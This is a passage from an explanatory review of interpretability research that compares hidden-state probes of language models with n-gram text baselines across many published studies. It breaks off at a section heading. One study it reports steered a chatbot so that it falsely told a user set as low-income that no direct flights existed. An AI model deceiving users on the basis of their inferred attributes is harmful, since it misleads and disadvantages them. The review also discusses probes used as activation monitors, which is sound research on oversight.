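In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. When a player encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the enclosed discs flip to that player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board, but its preferred next move was legal 99.99% of the time. They then trained probes to predict from its hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty, and concluded that the model represents the board.

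A player has to keep track of the flips to know the board. Suppose a game begins like this:

1. Black plays C5.
2. White plays C6.
3. Black plays D6.
4. White plays C4, which encloses the disc on C5 between C4 and C6.

Black placed the disc on C5, but it is now white. A predictor that uses only who placed each disc would get this square wrong.

Garg used this distinction to define the floor, replacing n-grams with three increasingly detailed sets of facts about the moves, none of which involve flips. The accuracies below are for classifying squares as black, white or empty in 1,000 random games, where always choosing the most common answer gives 0.46.

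| Simple inputs | All squares | Occupied squares only |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| The above, plus whether the square was among the last four moves, by whom, and its distance from the last move | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| The above, plus whether anyone has played on the square, who, and how many moves ago | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Much of the 0.80 comes from empty squares, which are easy to identify from where the players have moved. On occupied squares, the third set is only 64% accurate because it misses the flips.

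Garg's linear probe of Othello-GPT has an accuracy of 0.74, below this floor of 0.80, so U is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. With only the first set as the simple inputs, U would be 0.33, so whether the probe seems to have found something depends on the choice of features. Garg prefers the third set, which is reasonable because the gap between its floor and perfect accuracy is exactly what the flips add. But a predictor that approximated some of the flips would raise the floor further.

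The low linear score is consistent with Li and colleagues' results, since they also described their linear probes as poor. Their claim rests on probes with a hidden layer, which had error rates as low as 1.7%. Garg's version of this probe was right 89% of the time and recovered 45% of the headroom, but it had fewer training positions than the original (about 4,700 per square). With the published accuracy of 98.3%, U would be around 0.9. The comparison is rough because the test games differ, but it suggests that the 45% mostly reflects Garg's smaller training set.

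As a baseline, Li and colleagues also tested probes on a version of the network with random weights. Those with a hidden layer were right at most 74.6% of the time. Predictions based on who placed each disc are more accurate, so the random network was the weaker of the two baselines here.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe is enough if the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty" relative to the player about to move. With these labels, Garg's linear probe reaches 0.99 accuracy against a floor of 0.81, recovering 92% of the headroom. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a similar result, with accuracy rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the sixth.

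The labels matter so much because a disc's colour is the product of two other variables. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. If the hidden state contains m and t, a linear probe can compute any weighted sum of them but not their product. A probe with a hidden layer can approximate the product.

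The linear probe on colours scored below the baseline even though the model represented the information. Changing only the labels of the squares allowed a linear probe to recover it.

Garg also gave a linear probe both the hidden state and the facts about disc placement. Compared with placement alone, this raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989 for "mine" and "theirs", but didn't improve it for colours, where it was 0.767 with the hidden state and 0.768 without.

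Li and colleagues separately tested whether the model uses its representation of the board to choose moves, which none of these scores show. They altered the hidden states until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the alteration.

### True and false statements

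Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wanted to know whether language models represent truth in the same way across different topics. They built datasets from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". They probed the hidden state at the end of each statement, in many cases with a *mass-mean probe*. This subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones:

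θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result is a direction, and the probe classifies a new statement by how far its hidden state lies along it.

Garg first trained n-gram classifiers within each dataset. Most scored close to chance (0.50), with 0.46 for cities and 0.53 for statements about companies. Marks and Tegmark had drawn the wrong countries in the false statements about cities with the same frequencies as the right ones, so statements ending in "China" were no more likely to be true than others. N-grams did somewhat better on Spanish translations (0.65) and on a collection of miscellaneous claims (0.62).

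The exceptions were two datasets of number comparisons, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", where n-grams reached 0.99 and 0.97. The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, written as words and without multiples of ten. To see how counting words can solve this task, take "Ninety-two is larger than sixty-one". The classifier receives the words "ninety" and "sixty" and also the pair "than sixty". It can give each of the tens a weight equal to its value, and subtract twice that value when the word follows "than":

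90 + 60 − (2 × 60) = 30

This is the difference between the tens. For the units, it can subtract the value of each word and add twice the value of the one that comes before "is":

−2 − 1 + (2 × 2) = 1

The total is 92 − 61 = 31, and a positive total means that the statement is true. In principle, a linear classifier can therefore compare any two numbers in the dataset, and it can learn the weights from the labels without prior knowledge of what the words mean. A high probe score within these two datasets is weak evidence that the model represents truth.

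Testing on a different dataset is more informative because word cues learned from the training data usually don't predict the labels there. For this *transfer test*, Garg trained the n-gram classifier on the same statements as the probe and tested both on another dataset.

| Training statements | Test statements | Floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
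| Cities, with and without "not" | Spanish translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger" | "Smaller" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, U is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. Weights for "ninety" and "than sixty" don't help decide whether the Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor", so the floor of 0.49 is at chance. The probe must be using something that number comparisons and translations have in common inside the model.

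That something could be truth or the probability of the text. Among the Spanish translations, the truth of a statement and the probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to it have a correlation of 0.95. The negated translations in the second row help to separate the two explanations, because adding "not" makes the true statements less probable than the false ones and the correlation becomes −0.89. The probes still classify 96% and 99% of these correctly. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish probable from improbable text, and these did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability conflict. But they acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief, because all their statements are simple and uncontroversial.

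The floor in the last row is 0.00, below the 0.50 expected from guessing, because a classifier trained only on "larger" statements has no weight for the word "smaller". It gives "Ninety-two is smaller than sixty-one" the same total of 31 as the "larger" version and labels it true. The same happens with every pair of numbers, so the classifier gets every "smaller" statement wrong, even though it is almost always right about "larger" ones.

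The 13B model's probe scores 0.07, so it makes nearly the same mistake. Marks and Tegmark had noticed in plots of this model's hidden states that true and false "larger" statements separate in one direction, and "smaller" statements in the opposite one. The probe seems to have learned something like "the first number is bigger". In the 70B model, the two datasets separate along a common direction, but a probe trained on "larger" alone still scores only 0.55 on "smaller", little better than guessing.

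Garg doesn't calculate U in such cases. With a floor of 0.00, the 70B model's probe would get a U of 0.55, which would wrongly suggest that it had recovered half of the headroom. A true floor can't be below chance, because a predictor can always ignore its input and guess.

The third row has a similar explanation. Each test statement is a training statement with "not" added and the label reversed, so a classifier that has memorised pairs of cities and countries gets the test statements wrong. The 70B model's probe also falls below chance, at 0.37. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe trained only on cities may pick up a "close association", such as the one between Beijing and China, which goes with true statements in one dataset and false ones in the other. Training on both versions removes this cue, which is why the probe in the second row does much better.

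High accuracy on a transfer test still doesn't establish that the model uses the direction the probe found. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the hidden states of false translations and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "true". In the 13B model, the direction from the probe trained on both sets of number comparisons moved the answer only 26% of the way, although that probe classified 97% of the translations correctly. The direction from the probe trained on both sets of cities moved it 85% of the way.

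### User attributes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chatbot interface that displays what the model seems to assume about its user. They found no suitable conversations with users whose attributes were known to train the probes on, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat invent conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The prompt for gender included the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

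They trained two kinds of linear probe on Llama-2-Chat-13B. For the *reading probes*, they appended "I think the gender of this user is" (or another attribute) to the conversation and used the hidden state of the last token. For the *control probes*, which are used to change the model's behaviour, they used the hidden state at the end of the user's last message. The table compares both with Garg's n-gram classifier.

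| Attribute | Classes | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 2 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 3 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four reading probes score within the floor's confidence interval, and all four control probes score below the floor. The published accuracies somewhat favor the probes, because they come from the layer that scored best on the same validation data. U is not useful here because the floor leaves so little room for improvement that small differences in accuracy produce large values. Scoring two points above the floor on gender gives a U of 0.27, and scoring one point below it on education gives −0.24.

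Chen and colleagues argued that the probes were not simply picking up the text, because accuracy generally rose in later layers. However, the reading probe uses the last token of a sentence that is the same for every conversation, so before the first layer that token's vector contains nothing about the user. Attention has to bring in information from the conversation, and accuracy would rise in the same way if attention brought in only a few revealing words.

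The n-gram classifier does just as well when it uses only the user's messages, so the cues are in what the invented users write. Some of these cues are specific to the model that wrote the conversations. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's scored only 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to guess the users' ages, and it agreed with the intended label in 88% of conversations. The n-gram classifier's 98% may partly reflect patterns in the two models' writing that a reader without training examples wouldn't associate with age.

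Garg concludes that these accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user. The conversations were a poor test because their writers were told to make the answer visible.

Chen and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on probe accuracy. They shifted the model's hidden states along a probe's direction while it answered 30 questions per attribute, and had GPT-4 judge which of two answers fitted which kind of user. With the control probes, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly in 93% to 100% of cases. In one example, the chatbot offered direct flights to Hawaii, but said there were none after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low. The reading probes predicted attributes slightly more accurately but changed answers less effectively, with success rates of 80% to 93%. These experiments show that the directions affect what the model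 writes, which an n-gram classifier can't explain.

Chen and colleagues also tried the interface on 19 real people, whose messages were not written to reveal anything about themselves. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Always answering "adult", "female" and "college" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because at least 17 participants were adults under 65, 11 were women, and all 19 had a college degree. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and highly educated, and recommend a broader sample and a comparison with data from human users.

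## How do probes of recent language models fare against n-grams run in the same study?

Garg added n-gram baselines to published studies that lacked them. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers trained their own text classifiers on the same kind of data as their probes. The text classifier scores slightly higher than the probe in some comparisons, such as detecting jailbreak attempts. In others, such as predicting whether Llama 3.2 3B will answer a trivia question correctly, the probe leads by more than 20 percentage points. The lead depends on the label, the model, the number of labelled training texts, and how closely the test texts resemble the training texts.

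### Toxicity and sentiment

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained logistic regressions on the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. These probes use the hidden state of each text's last token, three quarters of the way through the layers. They predict toxicity labels from ToxicChat, a set of messages to chatbots, and sentiment labels from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The text baseline is another logistic regression, trained on TF-IDF weights for up to 10,000 single words and word pairs.

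One aim of the study was to move a probe from one model to another without labels for the second model. Lee and Kondor ran the same unlabelled texts through both models and fitted a linear map from the second model's hidden states to the directions that the original probes use. The original probe can then score texts using the second model's hidden states. The table gives the AUROC of the baseline, the original probes, and the same probes moved to a smaller Qwen model and to Mistral-7B.

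| Label | TF-IDF | Original probe, Qwen-7B | Moved to Qwen-3B | Moved to Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Content moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 |

On toxicity, the moved probes beat the word counts by 2 to 5 points, and the original probe beats them by 7. On sentiment, all three probes beat the word counts by 13 or 14 points. In the last two rows, the word counts beat both moved probes and come within 2 points of the original probe.

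Lee and Kondor attribute the gap on sentiment to how words combine, as in "not bad", which is positive although "bad" is negative. This can't be the whole explanation, because their baseline counts word pairs, so "not bad" can have its own weight if it occurs often enough in the training texts. The effect of the number of labels suggests that vocabulary matters too. The next table compares TF-IDF with probes trained from scratch on Qwen-3B, with the same number of labels for each.

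| Training labels | Toxicity, TF-IDF | Toxicity, probe | Sentiment, TF-IDF | Sentiment, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.668 | 0.705 | 0.542 | 0.780 |
| 500 | 0.836 | 0.896 | 0.710 | 0.958 |

The probe's lead over the TF-IDF n-gram classifier on sentiment depends partly on how many reviews are labelled. With 25 labelled film reviews, the n-gram classifier is barely better than guessing, while the probe reaches 0.780. People praise and criticise films in many words, and 25 reviews contain few of them. The probe has less to learn, because the language model's training has already given words like "dull" and "tedious" similar vectors. With 500 labels, the probe leads by 25 points. With all the labels, the n-gram classifier rises to 0.834 in one of the study's experiments and 0.845 in another, and the lead falls to about 13 points.

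The number of toxic examples is the main limit on toxicity classification. Only about 7.5% of the ToxicChat messages are toxic, so 500 labels include about 38 toxic messages, and 25 labels include about two. The full training set of about 5,082 messages includes around 383, and training on it raises the TF-IDF classifier's score from 0.836 to 0.904.

Lee and Kondor emphasise a different comparison, in which their moved probe reaches 0.952 on toxicity with "zero" labels and TF-IDF reaches only 0.836 with 500. But the original probe had already learned from labelled messages. The n-gram classifier could learn from the same messages, and it wouldn't need to be moved when the language model changes. A fairer comparison gives TF-IDF all the labels, and the moved probe then leads by 5 points.

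They also warn that the standard test overstates how well TF-IDF works, because the same predictive words appear in the training and test texts. To check this, they built two harder test sets. The first leaves out every test text that contains any of the 50 single words with the most predictive TF-IDF weights. The second has equal numbers of positive and negative texts with similar vocabularies. Here are the results for TF-IDF with all labels and for the probe moved to Qwen-3B.

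| Test set | Toxicity, TF-IDF | Toxicity, probe | Sentiment, TF-IDF | Sentiment, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.845 | 0.966 |
| Texts with the 50 words removed | 0.751 | 0.969 | 0.702 | 0.944 |
| Similar vocabularies in both classes | 0.706 | 0.852 | 0.831 | 0.969 |

The test with the 50 words removed puts the n-gram baseline at a disadvantage by design. The words come from the n-gram classifier's weights, so removing them takes out the texts that this classifier labels most easily, with no matching removal for the probe. A drop of 14 or 15 points is therefore unsurprising.

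The test with similar vocabularies is a more even comparison of the two classifiers. On toxicity, TF-IDF loses 20 points and the probe loses 10, so the probe's lead grows from 5 points to 15. The probe's drop shows that it had also relied partly on vocabulary. On sentiment, neither score changes much. Matching the vocabularies apparently left most of the useful sentiment words in place, so this test is less informative for sentiment than for toxicity.

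The study also shows why a random model is a poor substitute for a text baseline. Lee and Kondor moved their probes to a copy of Qwen-7B with random weights and got an AUROC of 0.580 for toxicity and 0.511 for sentiment. N-grams scored 0.903 and 0.834, so the labels can be predicted from surface features, but a reader who saw only the random model's scores might conclude that they hardly can.

### High-stakes conversations

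McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gap in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They wanted a monitor that takes little compute to run and flags conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical or investment advice. Their probes use the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80. The one that did best on their development data was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's score when combining them.

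The training data are about 8,000 messages that GPT-4o wrote in English, French, German and Hindi, each labelled high-stakes or low-stakes. The test data come from six other sources:

- conversations from a dataset about harmless assistants
- dialogues in which a model uses software tools
- medical reports
- conversations between doctors and patients
- posts about mental health
- prompts in several languages that people wrote to provoke harmful answers

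Each test set has between 86 and 2,984 texts, half of which GPT-4o labeled high-stakes. The researchers checked samples of these labels by hand.

The attention probe's AUROC averaged 0.916 over the six test sets. As a lower bound, McKenzie and colleagues trained logistic regressions and support vector machines on plain word counts or TF-IDF weights. The support vector machine with TF-IDF weights worked best. They describe its scores as "significantly worse" than the probe's but report them only in a plot.

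The training data is one of two design features that make the task hard for n-grams. In an early version, a few obvious words in GPT-4o's messages revealed the stakes. The researchers then asked for pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes messages that were as similar as possible, and used a bag-of-words classifier to remove messages in which words like "minor" or "trivial" revealed the stakes. An n-gram classifier trained on the remaining messages has few strong cues to learn from.

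The second is the change of source between training and testing. A medical report contains many terms that are absent from GPT-4o's invented messages, and a TF-IDF classifier has no weights for them. The probe can still use them, because Llama learned their meanings from its own training texts. The experiment therefore shows that the probe does better on unfamiliar texts, but not how well word counts would do if they had been trained on medical reports. The probe itself improved considerably when McKenzie and colleagues added as few as 32 examples from the test sources.

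Specific words may matter more in some datasets than in others. On doctor-patient conversations, probes that use only the highest-scoring token, or the highest-scoring short stretch of tokens, did nearly as well as probes that use the whole conversation. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that specific words may decide the label in this dataset.

Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to read the conversation and classify it directly, averaged 0.929, slightly more than the probe on the same model's hidden states. The prompted model also works from the text alone, so the probe's lead over TF-IDF comes from information in the text that word statistics miss, not from information that only the hidden states contain. The probe's practical advantage is that it needs about a millionth of the computation of a large monitor, because it reuses hidden states that the monitored model has to compute anyway.

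### Wrong answers and refusals

Kazei probes for whether a model will answer a question correctly, refuse, or *confabulate*, which means giving a wrong answer fluently and with confidence. This depends on the model, whereas toxicity, sentiment and stakes are properties of a text. The probe uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model has generated anything.

Kazei built ConfabQA, a dataset of 784 factual questions, to avoid a confound in earlier work. Researchers had often combined easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ended. "Correct" and "before the cutoff" are then almost the same label, so a classifier can do well by detecting a year such as 2025 in the question. ConfabQA adds 153 obscure questions about events before the cutoff. One is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer, Rod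 Steiger, was very probably in the training data, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently names another actor.

The small model Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong, according to labels that the model itself assigned in a separate run. A second model with web search agreed well with these labels (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Kazei reduced each hidden state to 16 numbers, trained a logistic regression at every layer, and tested it with five-fold cross-validation.

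The study scores every probe by its margin over the strongest of the four text baselines described earlier, one of which uses each question's expected difficulty. A probe counts as evidence about the model only if its margin is larger than the variation between the five folds. This rule is strict because a question's difficulty category alone predicts fairly well whether Qwen will answer correctly. Qwen answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those after the cutoff.

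| Prediction on ConfabQA | Model | Probe's margin in accuracy | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | Qwen3-1.7B | +7.4 points | yes |
| Refusal or wrong answer | Gemma 2 2B | +16.3 points | yes |
| Refusal or wrong answer | Llama 3.2 3B | +2.2 points | no |
| Correct or not, all questions | Qwen3-1.7B | +2.4 points | no |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | Qwen3-1.7B | +3.0 points | no |
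| Correct or not, obscure questions | Qwen3-1.7B | −2.5 points | no |

The accuracy of the correctness probes varied by 3 to 6 points between folds, so their margins over the baseline are indistinguishable from zero. Kazei also points out that the comparison slightly favours the probe, because its score is the best of 29 layers while the baseline's score is the best of only four classifiers.

One reason probes beat n-grams on refusal but not on correctness may be the layer they read. The refusal probe for Qwen is most accurate at the last layer, where the hidden state is a single linear step from the scores that determine the first word of the answer. A refusal usually opens with a stock phrase and a correct answer doesn't, so the refusal probe may partly be detecting the first word that the model is about to write. This is real information about the model that the text of the question doesn't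 contain in any simple form.

The failures on ConfabQA don't extend to every dataset. Kazei also used PopQA and TriviaQA, two older collections of factual questions, using samples with equally many correct and incorrect answers. On these, the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the strongest baseline by 21 to 25 points. Its margin was 5.7 times Qwen's on one collection and 2.2 times on the other, which puts Qwen's margins at roughly 4 and 10 points. Llama's refusal probe, which had failed on ConfabQA, led by 18 to 25 points.

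The wording of the questions probably explains some of this difference. Nearly every ConfabQA question about events after the cutoff names a year, and all of Qwen's refusals were on such questions, so the year is a strong cue for a baseline that has access to it. PopQA and TriviaQA date from 2023 and 2017, so they have no block of questions about very recent events that would make refusals easier to predict.

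Llama and Qwen were tested on the same collections, so the text can't explain why Llama's margin is so much larger. Model size doesn't explain it either, because Kazei found nearly the same margin for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters as for the small one. About 83% of Llama's margin remained after Kazei removed the refusals from the evaluation, so the probe was not just detecting refusals. When Kazei trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the most common label, which suggests that it had not merely learned the quirks of one dataset. Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had confidently answered wrongly, and the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma mention no such step. That training may have made Llama's hidden states more informative about its own errors, although Kazei did not test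 this directly.

### Human or AI author

Laubrock uses n-grams for a different purpose, to help explain why language models are bad at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A model might fail because the text lacks usable cues, because its hidden states don't represent them, or because its answer doesn't depend on them. The text baselines test the first possibility without using the model.

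The German texts are short chat messages by students, articles a journalist wrote for a local newspaper, and summaries of textbook chapters. Each human text has AI-written counterparts on the same subject. For the chats, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote ordinary messages, then imitated the individual student's style, and finally revised the results after students pointed out what still sounded artificial. The generated newspaper articles match the originals in length, number of paragraphs and key facts.

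This matching removes many easy cues. Laubrock also keeps each human text in the same fold as all the AI texts derived from it, so a classifier can't guess the author by recognising a topic from training and has to find signs of AI writing that carry over between topics. The chat corpus is small and uneven, with 61 human messages and 239 AI ones.

Laubrock compared the probes with the four baselines described earlier, two of which count n-grams. Probes on six open models and their chat versions separated human from AI texts well, and so did the classifier that used single words and word pairs. The models' own answers did not separate them well and often rated human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts.

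In a preliminary test with the chat messages, four commercial models labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI-written. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written those messages, recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own, respectively. Much of the shortfall comes from a bias against answering "AI". When the models also rated their confidence, Claude Opus 4.6's ratings separated AI-written from human-written messages with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. Human readers reached 0.82.

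Because the word n-grams do well, a good probe score here is weak evidence that a model has a concept of AI authorship. The hidden states might preserve only the wording that reveals the author. This doesn't affect Laubrock's main question, because the puzzle is that the models answer badly even though they have the cues available.

A training experiment suggests that the cues to authorship differ between kinds of text, so wording that indicates an AI author in a news article may indicate a human one in a chat. Laubrock fine-tuned a model on data that included 2,000 news texts with correct authorship labels. The model's answers improved on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on the chats it tended to label human texts as AI and AI texts as human, as did a probe trained on news.

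### Emotions, levels of questions and steps of reasoning

**Emotions.** Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the emotion in a short description of a situation. They took 400 descriptions for each of ten emotions from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of people's descriptions of experiences that go with a given feeling. They trained on 80% of the 4,000 descriptions and tested on the rest, averaged the hidden states over all tokens, and chose the layer by cross-validation within the training set.

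The probe on layer 11 classified 63.6% of the test descriptions correctly, compared with 54.6% for TF-IDF and 10% for guessing. With 800 test descriptions, the 9-point lead over TF-IDF is about 72 more correct answers, too many to be explained by chance. But TF-IDF, which uses only word counts, beat guessing by 44.6 points, more than four fifths of the probe's 53.6-point lead over guessing.

Neither classifier could come close to 100%, because some of the labels hardly differ. The ten emotions include "afraid" and "terrified", "angry" and "furious", and "sad" and "devastated". One description labelled "angry" is about a window broken with a soccer ball, and one labelled "furious" is about a dent in a car door. No reader could reliably tell from such texts which word the writer had been given. Other descriptions name the feeling almost directly, as when the writer was "scared" of a mountain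 lion, and these are easy for both classifiers.

A sparser probe, which uses only some of the numbers in the hidden state, reached 60.9%. It left 63% of its possible weights unused and was still 6 points ahead of TF-IDF. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that the model spreads information about emotions over many of the hidden state's numbers.

**Levels of questions.** Teachers use Bloom's taxonomy to sort questions by what they demand of a student, from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. For *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) collected 1,128 questions, 188 for each of the six levels. Computer science students had asked some of them, and the others came from an educational dataset. They probed the last token's hidden state in four models with six-fold cross-validation.

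Raimondi and Gabbrielli's probes reached 90% accuracy at layer 2 of Qwen3-4B, at layer 4 of both Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, and at layer 11 of Gemma-3-4B. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, and they report that surface-level text baselines score lower than the probes. They also acknowledge that the probes do well above chance from the earliest layers, which they attribute to the words in the questions.

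A question's wording is a likely cue to its label. A question that begins "What is" often asks for a fact, while one that begins "Design" asks for something new. The probes mostly confused neighbouring levels, as one would expect if the hidden states reflect difficulty, but they also repeatedly confused "apply" with "create", which are far apart in the taxonomy. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect this is because questions at both levels are often phrased as instructions. If so, the probes were responding partly to a question's wording and not only to how much thought it requires.

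In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that models write out while solving mathematical problems. They collected 500 to 700 correct solutions per model and dataset. GPT-5 then divided the solutions into passages and assigned each passage one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts, doing arithmetic or stating the final answer. To check these labels, the researchers had people label 84 passages, and GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 64 of them.

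The researchers trained their probes on at most 300 passages per operation and tested them on at most 60. For the text baseline, they used the better of a plain word-count classifier and a TF-IDF classifier. They also trained a classifier whose only input was the passage's position in the solution. The table shows AUROC averaged over the eight operations.

| Model | Position only | Text only | Probe |
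|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The probe leads by 9 points for Qwen3-8B and by 10 for Gemma4-31B. For a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, the lead is only 4 points.

A passage's position helps predict its operation because solutions tend to begin by restating the problem and end with the answer. The words help too, since someone stating a result tends to write "therefore" and arithmetic consists largely of digits. A classifier given both would be a stricter baseline than one given either alone, since a hidden state can contain both. The hidden state can also contain information about the problem and the earlier reasoning, which counts of the passage's own words leave out. When Jeong and colleagues blocked attention to the earlier reasoning, the hidden states at the start of a passage reflected its operation less well. Some of the probe's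 lead may therefore come from what the model wrote before the passage.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether the probe relies only on typical words by selecting passages that contain vocabulary strongly associated with a different operation. The probe's AUROC on these passages was still 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B, so it must use something besides those words, though this could be the rest of the passage or the context before it.

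### Where n-grams come close

The next table lists the leads from smallest to largest. For labels from the toxicity and sentiment study, it uses the original probes on Qwen-7B and the TF-IDF classifier with all labels.

| Label | Model | Measure | Probe's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, obscure ConfabQA questions | Qwen3-1.7B | accuracy | −2.5 |
| Jailbreak attempts | Qwen-2.5-7B | AUROC | −0.7 |
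| Content moderation | Qwen-2.5-7B | AUROC | 1.6 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, ConfabQA | Llama 3.2 3B | accuracy | 2.2 |
| Correct answer, all ConfabQA questions | Qwen3-1.7B | accuracy | 2.4 |
| Correct answer, ConfabQA questions before the cutoff | Qwen3-1.7B | accuracy | 3.0 |
| Reasoning operation | Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC | 4.1 |
| Toxicity | Qwen-2.5-7B | AUROC | 7.3 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, ConfabQA | Qwen3-1.7B | accuracy | 7.4 |
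| Reasoning operation | Qwen3-8B | AUROC | 8.8 |
| Emotion | Llama-3.2-3B | accuracy | 9.0 |
| Reasoning operation | Gemma4-31B | AUROC | 9.7 |
| Sentiment | Qwen-2.5-7B | AUROC | 14.1 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, ConfabQA | Gemma 2 2B | accuracy | 16.3 |
| Correct answer, PopQA and TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | accuracy | 21 to 25 |

Points of AUROC and points of accuracy are not equivalent, and a lead of a given size closes more of the gap to a perfect score when the baseline is already high. On toxicity, the probe's 7.3-point lead over TF-IDF closes three quarters of that gap. On emotion, its 9.0-point lead closes only a fifth, although the labels are too similar for any classifier to close the whole gap.

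N-grams do nearly as well as probes when a limited set of words or phrasings marks the label and recurs in the test texts. Toxic messages tend to share insults, and ConfabQA's questions about recent events mention the same few years. This can be true even when the label is complex. Whether Qwen3-1.7B will answer a question correctly depends on what the model has learned, but on ConfabQA the question's subject, date and expected difficulty predict it about as well as the hidden state does.

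Sentiment is expressed in a larger vocabulary, so an n-gram classifier needs many more labelled examples to cover it. The high-stakes test texts come from new sources, which removes the recurring words. On PopQA and TriviaQA, a question's wording is a much weaker predictor of whether Llama can answer it correctly, and hidden-state probes have their largest lead over n-grams.

A probe's lead over the text baseline can vary widely for the same label, which is a reason not to rank labels by one result. On the same ConfabQA questions, the refusal probe leads by 2 points on Llama and 16 on Gemma. Each model refuses different questions, so the refusal labels differ and the text baseline has to be retrained for each model.

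## What makes the comparison between probe and n-grams fair?

A probe's lead over n-grams also depends on how the researcher runs the comparison. On Russian verb tense, the best linear probe in *RuSentEval* is 99.8% accurate. That is 2 points above an n-gram classifier that counts characters and 46 points above one that counts multilingual BERT's sub-word pieces. Other choices, such as how to split the data and which layer to report, can also affect whether the two methods appear to tie.

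### The same text for both sides

The n-gram classifier should receive the same text the model has read when it computes the hidden state. Kazei does this by probing the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and counting n-grams in the question. If the probe were applied in the middle of the answer, the n-gram classifier would also need the answer up to that point. Otherwise the probe could detect a word like "unfortunately" that the classifier never receives.

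Truncation can also give the probe and the n-gram classifier different text. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) uses probes to predict which of two replies a person preferred. Both texts in a pair begin with the same conversation, so cutting long texts from the right removes the part that differs. The probe's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.6% after the truncation was corrected. An n-gram classifier trained on the uncut texts would have had an unfair advantage over the uncorrected probe.

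In the word-form tasks of *Morph Call*, the probe has an advantage over the n-gram classifier because only the hidden state draws on the rest of the sentence. The near-ties on those tasks are therefore stronger evidence for the n-grams than if both classifiers had used the same text.

### The same labels and splits

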